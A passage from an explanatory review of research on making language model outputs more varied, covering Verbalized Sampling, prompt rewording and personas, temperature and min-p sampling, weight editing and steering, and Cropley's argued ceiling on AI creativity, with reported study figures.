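Zhang and colleagues tested the method on continuing poems, writing stories from an opening line and telling jokes. They collected 30 answers to each prompt and measured diversity as 1 minus the average embedding similarity, expressed as a percentage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the quality of the answers. The table shows averages across nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

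| Task and measure | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, quality | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as separate requests for one answer did. Asking for a plain list of answers produced 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 85% for jokes. So most of the benefit comes from asking for several answers together, which lets the model take its earlier answers into account.

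One story prompt was the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three printed stories from separate requests, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves one side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, one story is about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, another is about the last star going out, and a third is about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Human raters also found the answers more varied with Verbalized Sampling. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of poems an average of 1.90 for separate requests, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for Verbalized Sampling. Pairs of jokes scored 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, but the raters judged only how different the answers were, not their quality.

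*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no consistent advantage over a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the correct answers within 100 attempts when asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of this gap seems to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, because a plain request placed there yielded 76.3%.

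### Quality and model size

On average, quality fell slightly for poems and jokes and by about three points for stories, but the change varied between models. On poems, Verbalized Sampling lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 48.7 to 41.5 and GPT-4.1's from 68.6 to 63.7, but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 60.6 to 69.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge, so its scores for its own poems should be treated with some caution. Like the reward model in the DivPO keyword test, it may have scored unusual writing too low.

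Asking for five more answers in the same conversation worked better for poems and stories than starting again. It raised the average diversity of poems to 23.2 and their quality to 66.4, both higher than for separate requests. For stories, diversity was 36.0 and quality was 59.0, close to the original 59.7. Joke quality fell slightly further, to 81.7.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report that the larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity. Their detailed results support this only for poems, and even there, with the basic prompt, only Gemini's larger model gained more. On stories, the basic prompt raised diversity by 10.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 10.4 for GPT-4.1 mini, and by 11.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.4 for Flash. The smaller models also gained slightly more on jokes. There is better evidence that larger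 models lose less quality on stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost none, while Flash lost three points.

Verbalized Sampling also recovers some of the variety that later training suppresses. Zhang and colleagues gave the poem task to successive versions of Tülu 3 70B, whose base model scored 45.4% for diversity. With separate requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. This fits Yun and colleagues' evidence that training does not erase the more varied answers.

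### Can the stated probabilities be trusted?

The probability of a joke could mean the probability of its exact wording or of the idea behind it, and the prompt gives no rule for deciding which jokes share an idea.

In the most favourable test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the 50 US states. Their averages over ten replies closely matched how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text (Kullback–Leibler divergence 0.12). However, a model can use California's size and fame to make a good guess at how often people write about it, and there is no similar check for coffee jokes.

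Other work gives reasons for doubt. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which asks models to assign probabilities to 300 US airports as travel destinations, cites earlier evidence that the numbers models give are poorly calibrated. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put survey questions to a model 50 times under each of several personas. In 57 of 100 combinations of question and persona, the model gave the same answer every time. Even when the target was a spread of answers, the model's most common answer made up 98.7% of its replies on average. A model may therefore describe a varied distribution but still give the same answer almost every time it is asked for just one.

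Zhang and colleagues also had models play people whom a partner tried to persuade to donate to a children's charity, and compared the simulated donations with real ones. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. The distance averaged 0.390 for ordinary prompting and 0.287 for a plain list of possible replies. With Verbalized Sampling, it was 0.246 when the software chose among five replies according to their stated probabilities, and 0.198 when the model decided how many replies to offer and the software ignored the probabilities. Because the number of replies also differed between these two versions, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the stated probabilities, but it gives no sign that they helped.

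Users can still get more diverse answers by asking for improbable ones, without relying on the probabilities the model reports. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers became more diverse as the prompt lowered the maximum probability allowed. Asking for a "percentage" or "confidence" instead of a probability also increased diversity.

### Rewording the request

A user who wants only one answer may prefer to change the wording of the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" and similar requests, using 15 models and 12 topics, with 50 answers from each model to each version. They chose the wordings in advance:

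- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original and memorable metaphor without clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected field, with "bonus points" for creativity
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- asking the model to think of the metaphor that most language models would give, and then to take a different approach

They measured variety using effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the embeddings spread. It uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas, but applies it to the share of variation in each direction. Embeddings that spread equally in ten directions have an effective rank of 10.

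All five wordings raised the average effective rank, and the poet persona raised it most, from 17.4 to 28.9 within single models and from 43.7 to 120.2 in the pooled answers of all 15 models. The poet persona also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers do not explain the gain.

The effect on ideas was less clear. A language model again labelled the main idea in samples of the answers, and the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet persona and to 3.97 with the request to avoid what other models would say. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only 12 topics the test could easily miss a modest increase.

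Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these unclassified answers may contain ideas too unusual to group with others, and some may be too obscure to express a clear idea. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so it is unclear how many of these answers readers would welcome.

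According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the benchmark *NoveltyBench* (Yiming Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a system prompt asking for novelty was only marginally effective. It used a classifier trained on human judgements to determine whether answers were different. This result agrees with the idea labels better than with effective rank. A request for novelty can apparently change an answer's imagery and vocabulary much more than its idea.

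Jiang and colleagues concluded that reducing homogenisation would require changes in training. The gains from rewording prompts are evidence against the strongest form of that conclusion, since a company could add similar instructions to its system prompt without users doing anything. They are weaker evidence that rewording solves the problem, because users notice repeated ideas as well as repeated phrasing.

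### Simple instructions and formal creativity methods

Consultants and designers have developed methods to help people get past their first ideas, and a prompt can describe such a method to a model. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 prompts on five models. Two were plain requests for many diverse and creative solutions. Others described methods such as brainstorming, design thinking and TRIZ, an approach to inventing that grew out of engineering. Four were new prompts written specifically for language models. One asks for "wild, futuristic, or playful directions", and another tells the model to go outside conventional categories of ideas.

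Carichon and colleagues used 81 design problems, such as designing an irrigation system or finding a way to promote diversity in a university. Each problem also appeared in six versions with an added adjective, and some of the adjectives were surprising. They measured each idea's novelty as its embedding distance from the nearest idea that plain requests had produced for the same problem without an adjective.

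| Prompt | Ideas per list | Novelty | Novelty of the top five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 19.2 and 24.2 | 0.474 and 0.468 | 0.571 and 0.586 |
| Best brainstorming prompt | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.616 |
| Best TRIZ prompt | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.597 |
| Best prompt written for models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.633 |

The best TRIZ prompt produced ideas with the highest average novelty, but fewer than half as many ideas as the best prompt written for models, which also had the most novel top five. More elaborate methods did not reliably help. One of the four design-thinking prompts scored 0.464, slightly below both plain requests. Carichon and colleagues suggest that explicit instructions to be wild or unconventional matter more than the steps of a method. This fits the results, but they did not test it by comparing prompts that differed only in those instructions.

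The measure gives the other prompts some advantage over the plain requests, because the reference set consists of ideas from the plain requests. Carichon and colleagues therefore also measured each idea's distance from the ideas a model gave across all 25 prompts. The best prompt written for models scored 0.294 on this measure, while the plain requests scored 0.235 and 0.237, so the gain does not depend only on the choice of reference set.

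No people rated the ideas. As a rough check on relevance, Carichon and colleagues measured the share of the problem's keywords that appeared in each idea. The share was 0.239 for the best prompt written for models and between 0.244 and 0.266 for the plain requests, so the ideas seem to have stayed on topic. But an idea can contain keywords such as "irrigation" without being useful to a farmer.

The prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the five models kept drawing on shared themes, especially digital technology. Carichon and colleagues base this on embedding distances between the models' ideas and on each model's 100 most frequent keywords. They had no human answers for comparison, but the overlap suggests that users who ask different models for something wild may still get similar proposals.

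Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar. They averaged each model's embeddings and measured how much the averages differed between models. The poet persona raised the effective rank of the averages only from 6.5 to 8.1, and average similarity, a simpler measure, did not fall. Rewording the prompt seems to add more variety within each model than between models.

### Giving each session a different starting point

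A general request for originality leaves the model to choose a direction. Terwiesch and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o specific directions, again asking for products that students could buy for $50 or less. The table shows the diversity of 100 ideas from each method, measured as before.

| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, for comparison | 0.773 |
| A different persona in each session | 0.757 |
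| Needs identified by students | 0.739 |
| A different design constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| List ideas, then revise them | 0.698 |
| A different Shakespeare sonnet in each session | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with the plain request | 0.679 |
| Asking twice for bolder versions | 0.575 |

In the persona condition, each of 20 sessions began by giving the model a persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. This closed about four-fifths of the gap in similarity between the ideas from the plain request and the students' ideas. The personas had to differ from one another, because when they were all first-year business students, the ideas were almost as similar as those from the plain request.

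The constraints included working without electricity and folding flat enough to fit in an envelope. Constraints like these can rule out the model's usual products. The sonnets only added random text unrelated to product design, and they made little difference.

More extreme personas and constraints did not always produce more diverse ideas. Varied student personas produced more diverse ideas than outlandish ones, such as a time traveller or a sentient cloud. The most effective set of constraints was extreme but physically possible, such as working on the summit of Mount Everest or fitting inside a walnut shell, while impossible constraints, such as running on happiness, were less effective. A product that works on Everest may be hard to make for $50, and few students need one, but Terwiesch and colleagues did not report ratings of feasibility or purchase intent for these ideas.

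The list-then-revise prompt helped less here than in Deng and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Deng and colleagues' plain request asked for one idea at a time, while Terwiesch and colleagues' plain request already asked for many ideas together, so there was less to gain from planning a list.

Asking GPT-4o for bolder ideas made the set less diverse. The model rewrote each of 100 ideas twice to make it bolder, and many of the results gained similar features, particularly scents. A scented notebook may be more unusual than an ordinary one, but adding scents to many products makes them more alike.

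In the approach based on human needs, GPT-4o read a student's idea and proposed ten other solutions to the same problem, and the researchers picked one at random. If a student had suggested shoes with removable heels, the model might look for other ways to walk comfortably after a formal event. This worked well but required 100 student ideas, so much of the variety came from people. The approach may suit a company that already has a list of customer complaints.

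### Using several models or asking for more ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled ideas from four companies' models, taking 25 from each. The pool's diversity was 0.763, not significantly different from the students' 0.773. The most varied of the four models scored 0.756 on its own, so pooling was only slightly better than using that model alone. The main advantage of pooling is that a user does not need to know in advance which model is most varied.

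This seems to conflict with Parikh's finding that different models often give the same one-word answer, but the tasks differ. A request for one word shows only each model's most common answer, whereas each model in the pool had written 2,000 product ideas, and the researchers drew from these at random. Models may share their most common answers and still differ in the less common ideas that appear in a long list.

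A simpler approach is to generate far more ideas than needed. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest idea from GPT-4o. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711. The average was still falling at 1,000 ideas, but the tenfold increase had reduced it by only about an eighth.

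Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as approaching human-level coverage. That seems generous, because we can't judge it without knowing how closely a second group of students would match the first. Student ideas far from anything GPT-4 proposed tended to appeal less to customers, so the missing ideas may matter less than their number suggests. Someone would still have to read or filter the 1,000 ideas, which could cost more than generating them.

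### Variety gained and quality measured

The table compares the methods using each study's own measure, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between studies.

| Change | Measure | Before | After | Quality, feasibility or relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of five jokes | Embedding diversity | 30.0 | 57.5 | Quality almost unchanged, as rated by a model |
| Five jokes with probabilities | Embedding diversity | 30.0 | 62.5 | Quality slightly lower, as rated by a model |
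| Poet persona | Effective rank | 17.4 | 28.9 | Not measured |
| Poet persona | Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99, not significant | Not measured |
| Best prompt written for models | Novelty of ideas | 0.47 | 0.53 | Keyword overlap similar or slightly lower; no human ratings |
| Different personas | Diversity of products | 0.679 | 0.757 | Not measured |
| Different constraints | Diversity of products | 0.679 | 0.735 | Not measured |
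| Needs identified by students | Diversity of products | 0.679 | 0.739 | Not measured |
| Four companies' models | Diversity of products | 0.756 for the best model | 0.763 | Not measured |

Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with answers they could check directly. They asked 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state, and collected 100 answers to each question. Separate requests produced 10% of the correct answers on average, a plain list produced 64%, and Verbalized Sampling produced 67%. Nearly 100% of the answers from separate requests were correct, compared with 96% for each of the other two methods, which is a small drop for someone who wants a wide range of correct answers.

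They also tested whether more varied problems make better training material. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each prompting method, another model solved them, and three small models learned from the solutions. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on problems from separate requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems requested as lists raised it to 34.3% and Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%. The more varied problems gave better results even though some were faulty. One printed example describes a line from corner A of a triangle to the opposite side as bisecting the angle at corner C, which is impossible.

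## What does more random sampling change?

Besides changing the prompt, developers and people who run models in their own software can change how the software draws each token. A higher temperature makes the draw more random. In practice, this varies wording more easily than ideas, and it makes mistakes more likely. People often call temperature a model's creativity setting because more randomness seems an obvious cure for repetition.

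### How temperature changes the draw

The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which are 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224. Dividing each by their sum of 1.505 gives about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. A temperature of 0.5 squares the original probabilities before dividing by their sum, which raises the first token's probability to about 0.96. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

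A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so high temperatures are riskier than the example suggests. Suppose the last 0.05 of probability is spread evenly over 1,000 unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 2, the square root of each one's probability is only 0.007, but together these add up to 7.07, compared with 0.894 and 0.387 for the two likely tokens. The software would draw one of the unlikely tokens 85% of the time.

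### Why words change before ideas

A short answer has many places where another word would do just as well, but often only one or two where the main idea is decided. Suppose 20 places each offer two suitable words, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Two answers would match in all 20 places only about once in 50,000 pairs, so their wording nearly always differs even at a temperature of 1. But if a single draw with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 decides the idea, two answers share an idea 67% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces this to 44%, but it also makes implausible words more likely.

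An unusual word also doesn't always lead to an unusual idea. If the model samples "slow" instead of "river" after "Time is a", the next word may well be "river".

A higher temperature can cause errors where only one token makes sense, such as in the second half of a name, because the software applies the same temperature there too. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of containing at least one wrong token, compared with about 10% for a ten-token answer. This calculation treats the errors as independent, but a wrong token stays in the text that the model continues, so one error can lead to more.

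### Tests of temperature

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with Llama 2-Chat 70B. They used the prompt "Write a story." to generate 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. They then compared each story's embedding with that of the story the model writes when it always takes the most probable token. Stories at higher temperatures were slightly less similar to that story, but the ranges overlapped a great deal. A higher temperature made unusual stories turn up sooner in a small sample, but lower temperatures could produce the same kinds of story.

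Thirty-six people also rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales, judging novelty against the standard story. For each increase of 1 in temperature, novelty rose by 0.31 points and difficulty in following the story rose by 0.24. Over the whole temperature range, novelty rose by about 0.6 points and difficulty by about 0.5. Temperature had no clear effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences fitted together.

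Both effects were only just statistically significant, and the raters saw at most five stories per temperature. The software also kept only the 50 most probable tokens at each step (top-k sampling). Without that limit, the stories at high temperatures would probably have been much harder to follow.

In a later test of product ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues varied GPT-4o's temperature. Diversity rose from 0.618 at a temperature of 0 (no randomness) to 0.679 at 1 (the usual amount), which closed about two-fifths of the gap with students' ideas, at 0.773. Giving each session a different persona raised diversity further, by slightly more than the temperature change had. The ideas were fairly varied even at 0, presumably because the model wrote many in one session.

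Raising the temperature further was not a practical way to close the rest of the gap. Terwiesch and colleagues found that output was often unstable above 1 and occasionally nonsensical even at 1. Slocum and colleagues' short stories had the same problem at 1.4.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Since unlikely tokens cause most of the problems, developers often remove them before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At p = 0.9, the value Jiang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the removed tokens hold at most 10% of the total probability.

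Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced, instead compares each token with the most probable one. It keeps a token only if

pᵢ ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the highest probability at that step and p_base is a setting, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the five most probable tokens have 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 sets the threshold at 8% and keeps only the first. If the most probable token had only 10%, the threshold would fall to 1% and many more tokens could stay.

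Min-p therefore removes most alternatives where one token clearly fits best and keeps more of them where many would do. Raising the temperature alone does not make this distinction. In another of their examples, a sentence about rainbows stops just before the word "light", which has a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 reduces this to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%, because it still keeps many unsuitable words. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%.

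### Does min-p improve the trade-off?

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper received one of the highest review scores at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not support the claim.

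The clearest results in favour of min-p come from tests whose questions have correct answers. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

| Temperature | No cut-off | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| 1.0 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.2 |
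| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Min-p protects accuracy at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. But the model solved 84.9% of the problems at a temperature of 0, so someone who only wants correct answers has no reason to use a high temperature.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared the best result each sampling method could reach given the same number of settings to try. They tested nine sizes and families of model on the same kind of problem, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out a problem with the prompt format, a second run gave nearly the same result, although min-p now scored higher for two of 12 models.

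These findings are compatible. Min-p helps at a fixed high temperature but does not raise the best score when the user can choose the temperature. It is useful for open-ended requests only if the high temperature adds enough variety to be worth using. Nguyen and colleagues found that min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than top-p on mathematics problems, using 20 settings of each. Schaeffer and colleagues' larger comparison measured only accuracy, so it does not test that result. However, a method that produces more varied solutions to mathematics problems may not produce more varied ideas for a story.

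### The human ratings of min-p

The human ratings are more relevant to open-ended writing. Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people read sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B and rate each set from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The table shows the results for the settings meant to give high diversity, with top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.05.

| Temperature and measure | No cut-off | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
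| 1, quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 1, diversity | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2, quality | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| 2, diversity | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3, quality | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| 3, diversity | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Nguyen and colleagues originally left out the ratings for stories generated without a cut-off, a third of all the scores, and added them only after Schaeffer and colleagues raised the omission. Their original statistical test also combined all the settings, including one with top-p at 0.1. At that setting, the most probable token alone is usually enough to reach the limit, so the model writes almost the same story every time. Including the diversity ratings from this setting, which were between 1.8 and 2.4, made top-p look much worse overall.

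Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests of whether min-p scored higher than an alternative in the high-diversity settings. Five results were significant, but only one remained so after they corrected for the number of tests. In that test, min-p scored higher on quality than sampling with no cut-off at a temperature of 3. In written comments, more participants preferred the stories without a cut-off than preferred those from min-p.

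Min-p could still have a small benefit, since it has the highest average in every row of the table. The ratings' greater weakness is that each set contained only three stories. With no cut-off, the "low diversity" and "high diversity" settings should be the same method, yet at a temperature of 1 their diversity ratings were 7.08 and 7.66. That difference is larger than most of min-p's leads, and it probably comes from the particular stories or the order people read them in.

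The ratings at a temperature of 3 are also odd. Stories generated without a cut-off still scored 6.83 for quality, but a closely related model of the same size solved almost no mathematics problems under the same conditions. The software that generated the stories may not have fully applied the temperature setting.

Nguyen and colleagues replied with a second human study, which used different software, longer reading times, one complete story instead of three short passages, and less extreme settings for top-p. They say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from the same data that min-p did better than the alternatives only at high temperatures, where every method received lower ratings than it could get at lower temperatures. If they are right, a writer looking for the best and most varied stories would gain nothing by switching to min-p.

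A third test used GPT-4 Turbo to compare stories sampled with min-p against ordinary ones sampled at a temperature of 1. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of comparisons, but the same setting with a different random seed won 52.9%, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p. Because these win rates measure preference, even a larger lead would not show that min-p makes stories more varied.

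The dispute affects how to interpret Jiang and colleagues' finding that most of the similarity between answers remained with min-p. In their later paper on the Artificial Hivemind, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other ways of changing the output without retraining, because nobody has shown that min-p increases diversity. Schaeffer and Kazdan worked on both critiques, so the second is not independent support for the first. The argument still holds, because the failure of one sampling method cannot show that all such methods fail.

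### Editing the model's weights

Temperature and cut-offs only adjust the probabilities a model has already computed, and largely keep their order. Other methods change which tokens are probable. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) do this in *CreativityNeuro* by editing a model's weights without retraining it.

The method begins with pairs of prompts, one creative and one not, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". As the model processes the prompts, the method scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the signal passing into it, added up over all the tokens. It selects the weights that score highest on the creative prompts and drops any that also score highest on the others. It then multiplies each remaining weight by 1 + α, where α sets the strength of the edit.

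Schapiro and colleagues asked six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to list ten unrelated words. The original models often repeated words such as "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone", and each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average. Editing reduced this share by 10.2 percentage points, to about 15.3%. The ten most common words could differ after the edit, so the fall does not just reflect one set of common words replacing another. Entropy rose by 0.59, which corresponds to an increase of about 80% in the effective number of words.

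The method gained less on longer answers. The average similarity between answers from the same model fell by 2.4% for creative uses of everyday objects and by 5.5% for invented game-show challenges. Schapiro and colleagues also chose each model's settings by its performance on the word-listing task, which favours the method on that task.

Human ratings suggest that individual answers did become more novel. Across the two longer tasks, 720 people compared answers from the original models with answers from models changed by this edit or a rival technique. The uses for objects that the edited models suggested scored higher for originality (d = 0.36) and surprise (d = 0.43) but lower for usefulness. Raters found one suggestion, hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba, original and surprising but not very practical.

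The edit also lowered accuracy on a broad test of factual knowledge by 3.1 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out weights important for the factual questions, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that the same weights contribute to both abilities. Their way of scoring weights may also be too crude to separate the two.

### Steering away from the usual answer

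Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, push each answer away from what the model usually writes, without changing its weights. Their system first generates 12 answers and averages their embeddings to locate the consensus. For creative tasks, it also collects phrases that appear in at least two of the answers. For technical tasks, it looks for stock phrases from a fixed list, such as "let's delve into".

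The system then writes a new answer with three changes to the usual procedure:

- **Subtraction.** A smaller, weaker model scores the same possible next tokens, and the system subtracts a multiple of its scores from the main model's. Tokens that both models favour become less likely.
- **Phrase penalties.** Every token in the collected phrases loses 4 points, which divides its odds by about 55. This also affects harmless uses of the same words.
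- **Fluency controls.** The system rules out tokens to which the main model gives a very low probability, and it limits repetition.

Khan and Wester switched these parts on and off to see what each contributed, and the table shows the results for creative tasks. Distance is measured from the consensus, and relevance is the embedding similarity between the request and the answer. Perplexity is high when the main model assigns a text low probability, and ordinary fluent text scores around 5.

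| Parts in use | Distance | Stock phrases per answer | Relevance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 1.38 | 0.434 | 5.9 |
| Phrase penalties only | 0.317 | 0.14 | 0.420 | 6.9 |
| Subtraction only | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.040 | 123,079 |
| Subtraction and fluency controls | 0.482 | 0.18 | 0.298 | 75.9 |
| All three | 0.484 | 0.04 | 0.299 | 71.3 |

Phrase penalties alone removed about 90% of the stock phrases with little loss of relevance. Subtraction caused most of the movement away from the consensus and most of the loss of relevance. Used alone, it produced the most "original" answers, as measured by distance from the usual answer, but they were close to gibberish. Distance is therefore a poor measure of novelty unless the text is also checked for coherence.

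In a separate experiment, Khan and Wester varied the strength of the subtraction while keeping the other two parts on. At the strongest setting, relevance was 30.9% lower than without subtraction for creative tasks (0.288 against 0.417) and 8.1% lower for technical ones (0.653 against 0.710). The creative answers contained 0.02 stock phrases on average, down from 0.20. The technical answers contained none of the listed phrases at any setting, so they lost relevance without any reduction in stock phrases. Relevance here measures only how closely an answer resembles the request, so an apt answer in unexpected vocabulary would also score lower.

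The strongest setting also did little to diversify answers in creative tasks, although it moved them further from the consensus. The average distance from the consensus rose from 0.293 to 0.500, but the average distance between answers rose only from 0.404 to 0.424. Half that strength produced more variety, with the distance between answers reaching 0.499. Simply raising the temperature to 1.5 did not consistently move answers away from the consensus.

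Sixteen regular AI users also rated answers written at the half-strength setting. On five-point scales, they rated these answers higher than ordinary ones for coherence (3.92 against 3.48) and usefulness (3.60 against 3.10). The difference in originality (3.40 against 2.85) was not quite statistically significant. These ratings suggest that perplexity overstates the harm to readability, but each person saw only one answer per method for each of three tasks, and nobody rated answers from the strongest setting.

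## Must a more novel answer be a less plausible one?

Khan and Wester's steered answers became less relevant to the request as they moved further from the usual answer. That may be a fault of their steering method, or it may reflect a limit on all language models, where any gain in novelty makes an answer less plausible. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, argues for such a limit in *"The Cat Sat on the …?" Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity* (2025).

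### Cropley's ceiling

Cropley starts from the standard definition of a creative product, which must be both effective and novel, and multiplies the two on scales from 0 to 1. The next step concerns how a model chooses words. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" fits well but surprises nobody, while "growling cloud" is surprising but makes little sense. According to Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, Cropley therefore treats novelty as the inverse of effectiveness, using a linear approximation. If E is effectiveness, then

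creativity = E × (1 − E)

The product is 0.09 when E is 0.9 and peaks at 0.25 when E is 0.5. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work. In a University of South Australia statement (2025), Cropley concludes that AI "can never reach professional or expert standards" under current designs.

The algebra is correct but not specific to language models. The same limit would apply to a novelist whose ideas lost novelty exactly as fast as they gained effectiveness. If novelty and effectiveness could vary independently, their product could reach 1. The argument therefore depends on the claim that they cannot vary independently in a language model, and that claim treats a word's probability as a measure of its effectiveness.

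Probability is a poor measure of a word's suitability because it is divided among all the suitable words. If twenty endings to a sentence are equally good, a model might give each a probability of 0.05. By Cropley's reasoning, each ending would then be almost useless, although a reader would accept any of them.

The prompt also changes which answers are probable. "The cat sat on the ballot papers" is an unlikely sentence on its own, but quite likely after a paragraph about an election count in a village hall. An answer can fit its context and still be novel, because novelty depends on what the reader has seen before. Suppose a model gives an idea a probability of 0.6 after a detailed prompt, but only 0.001 after the plain request most people would make. If the first number measured effectiveness and the second measured how expected the idea is, the product of effectiveness and novelty would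 be 0.6 × 0.999, or about 0.6. Dolan notes that Cropley's calculation assumes simple ways of generating text and does not cover every prompting strategy.

A defender of the ceiling could reply that the novelty then comes from whoever wrote the prompt. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) attributes the least obvious outputs to careful prompting. But a model can also write the prompt. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a separate hint for each answer. Asked what a time traveller notices first, the model without a hint described a shimmering sky and floating platforms. Given a hint to choose a single object that should not exist in that era, the model described an obsidian tablet containing pulsing strands of metal.

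Ratings of real answers also contradict the formula. If novelty were one minus effectiveness, the correlation between them would be −1, but novelty was almost unrelated to purchase intent in the product study and to feasibility in the study of research proposals. Some tasks do show a clear trade-off. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro and colleagues asked unmodified models for uses of everyday objects and found a correlation of −0.49 between the originality and usefulness of the answers. But originality accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in usefulness, so an answer can still score well on both.

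### A trade-off in an artificial task

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, studied a task in which they could calculate novelty and usefulness exactly. They built a large network whose points stand for concepts and whose links are labelled with letters. Each model first learned the individual links, then had to find a path from one concept to another that included certain labels and avoided others.

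A path counted as more novel if it was longer and used rarer labels:

novelty = a × (number of links) + b × (average of −log of each label's probability)

Here a and b are fixed weights. A path that broke any requirement had a usefulness of zero. For a valid path, usefulness rose with the number of requirements it met.

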